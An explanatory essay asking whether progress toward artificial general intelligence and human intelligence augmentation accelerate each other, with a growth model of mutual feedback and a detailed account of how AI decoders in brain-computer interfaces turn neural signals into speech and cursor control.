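# Do artificial general intelligence and human intelligence augmentation speed each other up?

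## The two lines of research and the claim that they converge

One line of research aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they do it. The other works on intelligence augmentation (IA), which is any means of raising people's mental abilities, including software, implants, drugs and genetic change. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. It belongs to both lines because it already depends on AI software to work and might one day augment its user. Some founders and writers believe that the two lines are converging, and some of them also believe that progress in each speeds up the other.

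The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, set a slightly lower bar for AGI in an essay for The Conversation, defining it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes his definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. This definition doesn't specify what the intellect runs on, so both a machine and a person with a sufficiently improved brain could qualify.

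As of December 2026, no public AI system fully meets the definition of AGI, but the gap has shrunk quickly. The strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They still often fail at whole jobs. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its own model.

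### Four kinds of augmentation

Software tools, from search engines to AI assistants, are by far the most common kind of augmentation. Whether they augment anyone depends partly on the definition. Erler and Müller distinguish tools from enhancements in the full sense, because a calculator gives its owner the right answer without making them any better at arithmetic. They use "intellectual augmentation" to cover both. This distinction probably matters less for whether augmented people would build AI sooner than it does in ethics, because a laboratory gains from a faster researcher whether or not the researcher's brain has changed.

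Brain implants also exist, though only patients have them, and the devices replace lost movement or speech. They do not raise general mental ability.

Stimulants and better nutrition give modest cognitive gains. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's 2014 notes on Bostrom's book, he thought drugs were unlikely to do much more but saw far more potential in genetics. In iterated embryo selection, for example, a laboratory would run many rounds of selection within a single human generation. Such genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Nobody can do iterated embryo selection yet, though some parents use genetic predictors to choose among IVF embryos, a much weaker procedure. Gene editing to improve cognition is also still a prospect. The US Government Accountability Office's *On the Horizon* (2024) mentions cognitive skills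 among the things that editing could potentially improve.

The last kind, whole brain emulation, is a working software copy of a particular brain. Bostrom described the procedure in his Conversation essay. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the connections between neurons, and a large computer would run this map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. No one has done this with a human brain. Emulation fits awkwardly under augmentation because a running copy of a person is both a human and a machine intelligence.

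### What a brain-computer interface consists of

*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain–computer interface as a device that records neural signals, decodes them and carries out the intended action. In most implants the sensor lies in or near the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement. When a paralysed user tries to move a hand, or imagines moving it, the pattern of electrical activity there changes even though the hand stays still. A program called the decoder learns from examples in which the intended movement is already known, then converts new activity into an output, such as a cursor movement, a click, a word, the movement of a robotic arm, or a current that makes the user's own muscles contract.

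Some systems also send signals the other way, by passing small currents into the brain. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people who received such stimulation over periods of two to ten years, more than 170 million pulses in all. It gave them sensations of touch, and still did so in the person with the longest follow-up. Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk founded, plans a device called Blindsight for blind people, according to *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Present devices can produce sensations through stimulation, but they are nowhere near being able to write a fact or a skill into someone's memory.

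BCIs differ mostly in where the sensor sits, and sensors closer to the neurons can pick up more of their activity. Penetrating electrodes, which go into the brain tissue, are the only ones that detect the firing of individual neurons. But a surgeon has to open the skull and the membrane beneath it to implant them, and the decoder typically needs frequent recalibration, according to *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (2025). The standard research model is a small silicon array with 96 electrodes. Neuralink instead uses flexible threads inserted by a robot. The best long-term safety record comes from BrainGate, an American research consortium. Xing and colleagues report 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, among its 14 participants over 12,203 days. About half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or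 the connector that passed through the scalp.

Surface electrodes rest on the brain, or on the membrane that covers it, without entering the tissue. They record the combined rhythms of many neurons but not the activity of individual ones. They still require surgery, and Xing and colleagues warn that the long-term risks are different rather than clearly lower. The devices can last, though. One woman in Utrecht used hers at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those it was her only way to start a conversation.

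The Stentrode, made by the company Synchron, is implanted without opening the skull. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians, describes 16 electrodes on a self-expanding metal tube, which doctors thread through the blood vessels into a large vein beside the motor cortex. A lead runs down through the neck to a unit under the skin below the collarbone. Placing the electrodes in a vein gives a coarser signal and adds a concern about clots. In an early trial called SWITCH, scans showed no blockage after a year, but only four people had received the implant.

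Non-surgical devices read the brain from outside, usually with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or with infrared light. The skull blurs the signal and strips out its higher frequencies. But anyone can wear one, and this is the only type that many healthy people use. Erler and Müller mention an EEG headband that a company tested in Chinese schools to track pupils' attention, and note that critics doubt whether it measures attention reliably.

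### How many people have an implant, and what it does for them

Counts depend heavily on what they include. These figures exclude hearing implants and the stimulators that treat Parkinson's disease, which are far more common but do not turn a person's intentions into commands. In 2022, GAO cited one company's estimate of fewer than 40 people worldwide. The 2026 edition of GAO's *On the Horizon* gives fewer than 70 as of September 2024, and Dohle and colleagues found 80 by mid-2025.

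In China alone, about 120 people have now lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), attributes 42 of the implants to StairMed, which makes penetrating devices, and more than 40 to a surface device called Beinao-1. Silverman reported in November 2026, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, that Neuralink has had more than 30 participants. Synchron had reached 10 a year earlier, according to the Chinese trade article *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (科技区角, 2026).

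Those three figures add up to about 160. They leave out most of the university programmes, which account for most of the 57 people Dohle and colleagues found in published papers. Probably about 200 people have had such an implant at some time. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates and the Chinese one counts only devices still in place.

The users are mostly people with spinal injuries, strokes or ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement). One device, NEO, is on the market. It is a surface implant that drives a powered glove. Chinese regulators approved it in March 2026, and surgeons had completed 14 commercial implantations by 5 December. Its first buyer, ten years after a car accident, can pick up objects and pour water. Yicai Global also reports that a year after surgery, 81.3 percent of trial participants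 had significantly better use of their arms and hands without any external aid. Neuralink's users move cursors, type and play games. Constantin (2026) reported in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with ALS in California has spoken through an implant for two years at 99 percent accuracy.

Strictly speaking, people without implants cannot move a cursor by thought, so Erler and Müller would count this ability as a "therapeutic enhancement." But a healthy person with a mouse would gain very little from it. Nothing in this record is an improvement in reasoning, memory, or the ability to do research.

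### Where the idea came from

The hope of joining people and computers is about as old as AI research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted that people and computers would form a close partnership and think as no human brain had thought before. He suspected that machines might eventually do the thinking alone, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who later introduced the computer mouse, set out a programme for building tools to help people think in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted the people who built the tools to be among their first users, so that each improvement would speed work on the next. His argument for acceleration covers only augmentation.

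The British mathematician I. J. Good made the machine version famous in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A commenter in SRG 4 applied the argument to people by replacing "machine" with "person". Another replied that the first ultraintelligent person might lack the resources to create a greater intelligence, just as a brilliant wasp would be unable to build a computer. The same doubt applies to Good's original argument, though a machine can be copied and run faster, while a child with enhanced intelligence takes two decades to grow up.

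Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, compared the two lines of research in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years, and he thought augmentation was probably an easier route to it than AI alone. That second judgment looks wrong so far for implants but more plausible for people working with software, which was a large part of what Vinge had in mind.

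Bostrom's 2014 book lists five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, enhancement of biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces (which he doubted would produce superintelligence), and networks and organisations that become more capable than their individual members. The number of paths made him more confident that one of them would succeed. A commenter in SRG 4 objected that the paths "are not independent". If so, the number of paths is a weaker reason for confidence than it seems, and someone who advances one path may unintentionally advance another.

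### What "converge" can mean

People who call the two fields convergent often mean that they share methods, and to some degree they plainly do. Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* credits simultaneous breakthroughs in AI with helping to move BCIs from theory towards the clinic, and the basic idea of artificial neural networks came from the brain. But shared methods don't imply much about the fields' future, since weather forecasting and banking use much of the same statistics and remain separate.

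Others mean that the two fields share purposes and funders. Musk founded both an AI company and Neuralink, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the BCI company Merge Labs. In Erler and Müller's summary, Musk says that AI will make people obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it. A common backer can move money and staff between two fields, but can also take resources from one to fund the other, so common backing alone doesn't show whether the fields help each other.

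The boldest meaning of convergence is that human and machine will join into a single system. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient of Neuralink's implant, has electrodes in his motor cortex that pick up the movements he intends, and software turns them into cursor movements. He can use the cursor to open a chatbot, as anyone else can with a finger, and he reads its answer with his eyes. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Arbaugh in LIFE magazine, overstates what the implant does when it describes AI as fused right into his brain.

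None of these meanings establishes that the fields "accelerate each other". That phrase combines two claims, that better AI brings augmentation sooner and that augmented people bring AGI sooner, and either could be true without the other. Bostrom asserted the second in his Conversation essay, writing that enhancing human cognition "would hasten the day when machines overtake us" because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. The evidence from shared methods mostly supports the first, since decoders improve when machine learning does. The roughly 200 patients with implants rely on them to move a hand or speak, so for now any speedup of AGI from augmentation has to come from software.

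## What mutual acceleration would require

A few writers have claimed that AI and human enhancement would form a full loop. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) predicted that people would use narrow AI, software that is good at one kind of task, to rewrite their own genes "in a positive feedback loop of mutual enhancement". They would simulate a change to their genetic data, adjust it and simulate again, and each successful edit would make them better at planning the next.

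Pearce, a transhumanist philosopher, didn't expect this to happen through designer babies, because gains passed down through generations would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He hoped instead for gene therapy for living adults later this century. He expected much of it to be self-experimentation, since proper trials would take decades and he doubted that ethics committees would approve them. He also cautioned that mice with extra copies of a gene involved in learning learned better but were more sensitive to pain.

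Pearce's account of mutual acceleration is mostly about human improvement. AI helps people edit themselves, and the edited people get better at editing. He says little about how they would improve AI. Bostrom does claim that smarter people would hasten machine intelligence, but that claim covers only one direction. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams based on his book, has arrows from enhanced biological cognition to AI and to whole brain emulation, but describes none going back.

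In Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu suggested a possible feedback loop in which better minds invent better machine learning, which speeds up the improvement of human DNA, which produces better minds. He was already working on one step, using machine learning to predict human traits from genomes. He expected those predictions to improve abruptly once researchers had data on about a million people.

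Loops of this kind are common in technology. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. In a collected debate with the AI theorist Yudkowsky, the economist Hanson described "tool aid cycles", in which one type of tool helps to improve a second, and so on back to the first. Most such cycles have contributed to ordinary growth without setting off an explosion. So showing that AI and augmentation form a loop would settle little without some idea of how strong the links are and how long each takes to work.

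### A model with two equations

Economists have a standard model of research that builds on itself, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In it, the rate of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains that doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate, because people duplicate each other's work (the "stepping-on-toes effect"). Ideas also get harder to find as the stock grows, because people find the easy ones first (the "fishing-out effect").

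The same form can describe two fields that help each other. The exponents in this illustration are assumptions, not measurements. Let A be AI capability and H be human capability, meaning the researchers' mental ability, including any augmentation.

dA/dt = a · A^p · H^b

dH/dt = c · H^q · A^g

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two capabilities grow. The constants a and c cover everything outside the model, such as money, regulation and the price of computing. The exponents do the following work:

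- p is the effect of existing AI capability on further AI progress. Fishing-out lowers it, and AI that helps with AI research raises it. At p = 0 the speed of progress doesn't depend on the level already reached. Between 0 and 1, a doubling of A speeds progress up by less than double, and AI left to itself grows more slowly than an exponential.
- q is the same thing for people. It is positive if augmented people are better at inventing augmentation, as Engelbart hoped.
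- b is the help that people give to AI. It is a cross-elasticity, the percentage by which progress in one field speeds up when capability in the other rises by one percent.
- g is the cross-elasticity in the other direction, from AI to people.

Both p and q are below 1 here, so neither field can keep up exponential growth alone. To see when the pair can, consider AI's growth rate in percent per year. Each one percent rise in A lowers that rate by (1−p) percent, because of diminishing returns, and each one percent rise in H raises it by b percent. AI's growth rate therefore climbs only if H grows more than (1−p)/b times as fast as A. By the same reasoning, the growth rate of H climbs only if A grows more than (1−q)/g times as fast as H. Both can be true at once only if those two ratios multiply to less than 1, which rearranges to:

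b·g > (1−p)(1−q)

Growth becomes faster than exponential when the help the fields give each other outweighs the diminishing returns within them. If the two effects are equal, growth can be exponential, and if the mutual help is weaker, growth is slower than exponential. *Technology networks* (2017) describes a simpler model in which activity in each field drives activity in the next in direct proportion. In that model, any closed loop of fields, however long, produces exponential growth. With two fields, this corresponds to p = q = 0 and b = g = 1, where the two effects are exactly equal.

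The left side is the product of g and b, so a large g can't make up for a b near zero. However much AI improves brain implants, AI and implants won't speed each other up until implants help someone do AI research.

Mutual acceleration in the everyday sense requires only that b and g be above zero, which is much less than an explosion requires. If p and q are both 0.5 and there are no links between the fields, AI capability eventually grows as the square of the time elapsed, so it quadruples whenever that time doubles. If people help AI with b = 0.3 but AI doesn't help people, capability grows about ninefold with each doubling of time. If AI also helps people with g = 0.3, it grows 32-fold. The two-way link makes growth much faster but doesn't cause a runaway, because b·g is only 0.09, well short of the 0.25 needed for faster-than-exponential growth.

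Ord warns that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, which is a problem for any model like this. Measuring A by its square would change both p and g, but it would change both sides of the condition by the same factor, so whether the condition holds would not change. The individual exponents mean little without a stated scale.

Several recent models share this structure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a condition for AI alone, that a product of elasticities must exceed 1, and calls estimating that product "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research fields and add a financial feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. The two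 equations above omit this loop, so they may understate the connection if profits from AI fund brain technology.

The assumption that p is below 1 matters because AI progress could otherwise run away by itself. Ord shows that p in Jones's equation can exceed 1 if AI does all the research and the amount of computing stays fixed. More efficient AI then amounts to more researchers, which raises p above 1 if the stepping-on-toes and fishing-out effects are weak enough. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research, along with 5 percent automation elsewhere, led to a mathematical singularity within six years. Human augmentation could bring such an outcome forward but wouldn't be necessary for it.

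Help from augmented people would matter most if AI's self-improvement loop fell just short of sustaining itself. If p is 0.9 and q is still 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.05, and the same modest links of 0.3 in each direction are enough to cross it.

AI assistants are both AI and a form of human augmentation. When a better model makes its users better researchers, H rises because A has risen, and this loop is hard to distinguish from AI improving itself. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement deliberately includes cases in which people still do almost all the work. Counting the same effect in both p and b·g would overstate the strength of the links.

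### What a lag does to the loop

In the equations, each field responds instantly to the other. In practice, an advance in one field takes time to have its first effect on the other, and this lag can matter more than the exponents.

Suppose that a form of augmentation makes AI researchers 20 percent more productive and that b is 0.3. AI progress then runs about 5.6 percent faster (1.2^0.3 ≈ 1.056). If AGI is five years off at the old speed and the augmentation arrives at the end of year four, it shortens only the last year of work and saves about 19 days. If AGI is twenty years off and the augmentation arrives at the end of year one, it shortens nineteen years of work and saves about a year.

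A much better augmentation wouldn't change the five-year case very much. Doubling researchers' productivity would save just under ten weeks, and any augmentation that arrives in year four can save at most the one remaining year. One that arrives in year six would save nothing. Forecasts of AGI's arrival differ by decades, so people who agree about how well an augmentation works could still disagree about whether it matters.

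These calculations are optimistic in one way, because they assume every researcher is augmented on the same day. The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect a value below 1. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. AI training runs and experiments likewise contain long chains of computation in which each step depends on the previous result.

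Trammell's argument is mainly about the number of researchers, and a more able researcher isn't quite the same as an extra one. Trammell treats better "research taste" as a separate way for AI systems to speed up research, and better taste in people would presumably speed it up too. A value of 0.3 might be too low for an augmentation that improves scientific judgement and too high for one that only helps people type faster. The value probably also falls as AI takes over more of the research, which would weaken the effect of human augmentation on AI progress just as AI became more useful for augmentation.

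Lags also limit how explosive a loop can be. Above the threshold, the solutions to the two equations reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that this can't happen if each trip round the loop takes a fixed time, however much each trip adds. Only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but a singularity requires the time per trip, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero fast enough.

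Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers run on computers and also design them, each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the model reaches a singularity after four years. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, even in AI. A loop that includes brain surgery or a childhood has a much longer minimum generation time. If AI's own loop takes months, it could repeat dozens of times before one generation of genetically enhanced children grew up, and by then they might have little left to contribute.

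### Rising together without a loop

Two fields can also advance together when b and g are both zero, if the constants a and c rise at the same time. Cheaper computing could easily raise both. Hsu notes that the graphics chips used for neural networks became cheap because of the video game industry, which was trying to advance neither AI nor human enhancement. The same kinds of chip can train a chatbot, fit a decoder to brain recordings and search genomes for useful variants. A graph of progress would therefore show both fields rising whether or not either had helped the other.

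The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change which technology arrives first. If cheap chips drive both fields, halting implant trials would not affect the speed of AI, while a chip shortage would slow both. If AI speeds up augmentation but augmentation does not speed up AI, slowing AI would delay augmentation, but slowing augmentation would not delay AI. Slowing either field would eventually slow the other only if each speeds up the other.

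Economic history has a good example of how to test for a loop. The historian Joel Mokyr argued that modern growth began when theoretical and practical knowledge started to feed each other in eighteenth-century Britain. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested this using about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. A language model trained on historical text scored how innovative each title or description was and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge. Koschnick then estimated one cross-elasticity from theoretical to practical knowledge and another for the reverse.

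He compared works on the same subject from the same year, so a general rise in publishing or prosperity couldn't produce the result. The link was neutral or negative in the early 1600s and turned positive around 1740. He also tested 14 fields that shouldn't have mattered, including poetry and drama, and found no positive effect.

The study can't rule out every shared cause. Fellows of the Royal Society and university-educated authors were more likely to draw on other fields. Koschnick takes this as evidence of how knowledge crossed between fields, but able and well-connected people might have read more widely and also been more inventive for other reasons.

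A similar study of AI and augmentation would have to find an effect in each direction. Some of the links are easier to test directly than the ones Mokyr studied. Researchers can run an old decoder and a new one on the same brain recordings to separate the effect of better software from that of better electrodes. To test whether augmentation speeds up AI research, a laboratory could augment a randomly chosen half of its AI researchers and compare what the two halves produce.

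Events that affect only one field would also help show whether one speeds up the other. If a safety scare stopped implant surgery for two years and AI kept advancing at the same pace, implants were probably not contributing much to AI, at least over that period. Another test would use a comparison field, as Koschnick did with poetry. A suitable field would buy the same chips but take little from AI research, as conventional engineering simulation does. If it sped up as much as brain decoding did, cheaper computing would be the likelier explanation for both. Rising totals of papers, patents or investment in AI and brain technology can't distinguish a loop from a shared cause, because both would produce them.

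## How AI turns brain signals into speech and movement

The most direct help that AI gives to augmentation is in decoding brain signals, and speech decoders have improved fastest.

### From spikes to a sentence

The most accurate speech BCI so far belongs to the Californian man with ALS who has spoken through an implant for two years. Casey, whom the researchers call T15, can move his eyes and, slightly, his neck, but strangers can't understand his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his system in enough detail to trace how it produces a sentence.

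In the summer of 2023, surgeons placed 256 electrodes, on four small arrays, in the part of Casey's motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to say something, neurons there fire in patterns that depend on how he is trying to move his lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. Every 20 milliseconds, software counts how many times the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, which usually means a nearby neuron has fired (a "spike"). It also measures the power of the signal in the frequencies where spikes show up. That makes two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all.

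A neural network takes in these numbers. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of the 39 speech sounds of English (phonemes), plus one for silence and one for a "blank", which means that no new sound has begun. The researchers know which sentence Casey was trying to say, either because they showed it to him on a screen or because he later confirmed the text, but they can't tell exactly when he attempted each sound. Their training method therefore adds up the probabilities of every possible timing of the right sounds and adjusts the network to increase that total.

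The last step turns sounds into words. A language model with a vocabulary of 125,000 words gives each possible sentence a probability, based on how often such word sequences occur in English. In a typical decoder of this kind, the software scores each candidate sentence roughly like this and prints the winner:

score = log P(sounds) + w · log P(words)

P(sounds) is the network's probability for the sounds in that sentence, P(words) is the language model's probability for the sentence, and w is a weight the designers choose.

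In an example with invented numbers, a user tries to say "I need my pills". The lips move the same way for P and B, and the network gives B a probability of 0.6 and P a probability of 0.4. The other sounds fit "pills" and "bills" equally well, so on the sounds alone "bills" is 1.5 times as likely. The language model, however, rates "pills" three times as likely as "bills" after the words "I need my". With w set to 1, "pills" comes out twice as likely overall, and the user gets the right sentence. With w below about 0.37, the system would choose "bills". With w set to 1, the system would also produce "pills" for a user who was trying to say "bills" if the network gave the same probabilities.

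When Casey finishes a sentence, a large language model re-ranks the best candidates, and the final text typically appears just under two seconds later. In *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues addressed this delay by using signals from surface electrodes to produce a voice continuously while the participant was still trying to speak.

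### The results since 2023

A team at Stanford built the first decoder to handle a large vocabulary (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*). The participant, known as T12, was a woman with ALS who could still make sounds but not intelligible words. The decoder used 128 electrodes and decoded her attempted speech at 62 words per minute, more than three times the previous record for any BCI, but it got almost one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words per minute.

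Casey's implant had twice as many electrodes in the speech area as T12's. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that he reached 99.6 percent accuracy on his first day, with a 50-word vocabulary and half an hour of training data. On the second day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and after another 1.4 hours of training data the accuracy was 90.2 percent. It later settled at 97.5 percent. However, the two error rates aren't directly comparable, because Casey spoke at only half T12's speed.

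The results below all use the 125,000-word vocabulary and sentences that the participant copied from a screen.

| Study and way of speaking | Electrodes | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues (2023), aloud | 128 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues (2024), self-paced | 256 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues (2026), aloud | 256 | 30.6 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues (2026), silent | 256 | 49.7 | 3.5% |

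Surface electrodes have produced faster but less accurate speech. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a participant who reached 78 words per minute with a 25 percent error rate. The system also drove a synthetic voice and an animated face.

The widely quoted 99 percent accuracy for Casey comes from these copying sessions. At home, where he says what he likes, he has used the implant for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words per minute. He marked 53.3 percent of them as exactly right at the first attempt, corrected another 12.9 percent, and rated 26.1 percent mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, the decoder got roughly 94 percent of words right. This estimate is crude, and the true figure may well be lower because errors tend to cluster. He judged strictly,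 not counting a sentence as exactly right if it was missing even a plural, and he often ran several sentences together.

Even so, this is a big improvement for him. His alternatives were a head-controlled mouse and an expert interpreter, each of which gave him fewer than seven words per minute, and he chose the implant over both.

### How much of the gain is AI

Willett and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the number of electrodes affects accuracy. They retrained their decoder on random subsets of T12's electrodes and found that each doubling of the number cut the error rate by a little under half. The language model also had a large effect. When T12 used a 50-word vocabulary instead of 125,000 words, the word error rate fell from 23.8 to 9.1 percent because the language model had so few words to choose between, even though the network was slightly worse at identifying sounds,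 with 21.4 percent wrong instead of 19.7 percent. With the large vocabulary, a better language model reduced the word error rate from 23.8 to 17.4 percent with no change to the network or the recordings.

T12's and Casey's recordings have since become the public benchmarks Brain-to-Text '24 and '25. The electrodes can't improve after the recording, so any later gain on these benchmarks comes from software. In *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an older recurrent network with their own decoder, which lowered the word error rate from 6.67 to 1.62 percent on Casey's recordings and from 9.76 to 6.19 percent on T12's.

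Some of that improvement came from a better network. Before any language model was applied, the share of wrong phonemes fell from 13.1 to 6.9 percent for Casey and from 21.2 to 13.2 percent for T12. Without a separate language model, the new decoder got 5.17 percent of Casey's words wrong and 12.61 percent of T12's. Adding one eliminated about two-thirds of his remaining errors and half of hers. These tests used stored recordings, where software can use the end of a sentence to interpret the beginning, so a live system might not do as well.

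The older network made about a third fewer errors on Casey's recordings than on T12's. The trend in Willett and colleagues predicts a somewhat larger reduction from doubling the number of electrodes, but comparing two people who speak at different speeds is a poor test of that trend. Electrodes and software have probably both mattered a lot, but the data don't show precisely how much each contributed.

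Feng and colleagues tried a range of ready-made AI models as the final part of their decoder, and found that models trained on audio generally suited brain signals better than models trained only on text. A small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, with 244 million parameters, got 6.8 percent of words wrong on validation data. Llama 3.1, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, got at least 10.5 percent wrong, and the largest Whisper did even worse. The larger models also seemed to overfit, which means they learned the noise in the small training set along with the signal.

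So general AI progress does help decoder research, but not automatically. Decoder researchers borrow heavily from speech recognition, while a much better chatbot might help them little. Computing power doesn't seem to limit them either, since Card and colleagues trained Casey's decoder in 24 to 36 hours on a single gaming graphics card. Advances can also take years to reach decoders. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but Casey's decoder didn't use one until early 2025, 600 days after his operation.

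### Movement, and an AI that guesses the goal

A movement decoder can't use a vocabulary to narrow down its output. To move a cursor, it has to produce a direction and a speed many times a second. Casey imagines moving his hand, and for most of the study a simple linear formula converted his brain activity into cursor movement. When Card and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network, the time he needed to gain control each day fell from 2.0 minutes to 0.8, and his total daily calibration fell from 16.9 minutes to 9.2. The cursor worked at least as well as before, so AI mainly saved him time. He recalls in Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that speech alone wasn't enough, because he needed a mouse to work independently. Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025) went beyond cursors in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding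 and quadcopter game control*, decoding finger movements so that a person with paralysis could fly a quadcopter in a game.

In shared control, a second AI, often called a copilot, infers what the user is trying to do and helps to finish it. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The participants were three healthy people and one man whose legs were paralysed after a spinal injury. All four wore an EEG cap, which requires no surgery.

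The cap's signal is too poor to show a detailed movement, so the decoder distinguished four actions instead. For the paralysed man, trying to move his left leg sent the cursor left, trying to move his right leg sent it right, trying to move both sent it up, and keeping still sent it down. A neural network identified the action, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements, turned the network's output into smooth movement. To keep the network from relying on eye movements, the researchers often asked for a left-leg action during training while the target was somewhere other than the left of the screen, so the direction of the user's gaze didn't reveal the right answer.

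In the cursor task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets around a central point and keep it there for half a second. The copilot, trained on simulated users, used the cursor's path and the decoded movements to estimate how likely each target was to be the intended one, and pulled the cursor towards the likelier ones. With its help, the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many targets per minute, and the healthy participants 2.3 times as many. The version published in 2025, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, reports a figure of 3.9 times for him.

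Most of the improvement came at the end of each movement. The median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, while the time to first reach the target didn't fall significantly. The copilot's task was easy because there were only nine possible targets, including the centre, all given to it in advance. A crowded screen would be harder, and in freehand drawing, where the user has no definite goal, the copilot would have nothing to infer.

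For the robot-arm task, a camera and an object-recognition model located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The user steered the arm, and the copilot grasped or released a block when the hand came within 2.5 centimetres of a suitable block or cross. The paralysed man put 93 percent of the blocks on the correct crosses. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), he took about six and a half minutes. Without the copilot, he failed every trial of an easier version that involved moving only one block at a time.

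In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), bioengineer Eduardo Fernández called the study a preliminary proof of concept. It had one patient and no control group, and the tasks were not meant to resemble daily life. An injury that paralyses only the legs normally leaves the hands working, so this man could presumably have used an ordinary mouse. People who can't use their hands may do well with an eye tracker, which also needs no surgery. Casey selected large buttons about one and a half times as fast with his eyes as with his implant, but the implant was far better for small ones.

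Decoding language without surgery is harder still. The UCLA cap could tell four actions apart, whereas Casey's implant distinguishes 39 sounds many times a second. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, warn that "decoded text" can mean picking the right sentence from a list, recovering the general meaning, or transcribing the exact words. Picking from a list of ten is far easier than transcribing a sentence new to the program. Some studies also decode language that a person is hearing or reading, so the experimenters already know the words and when they occurred. They wouldn't have that information if the person were trying to say something new.

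### Learning from more than one brain

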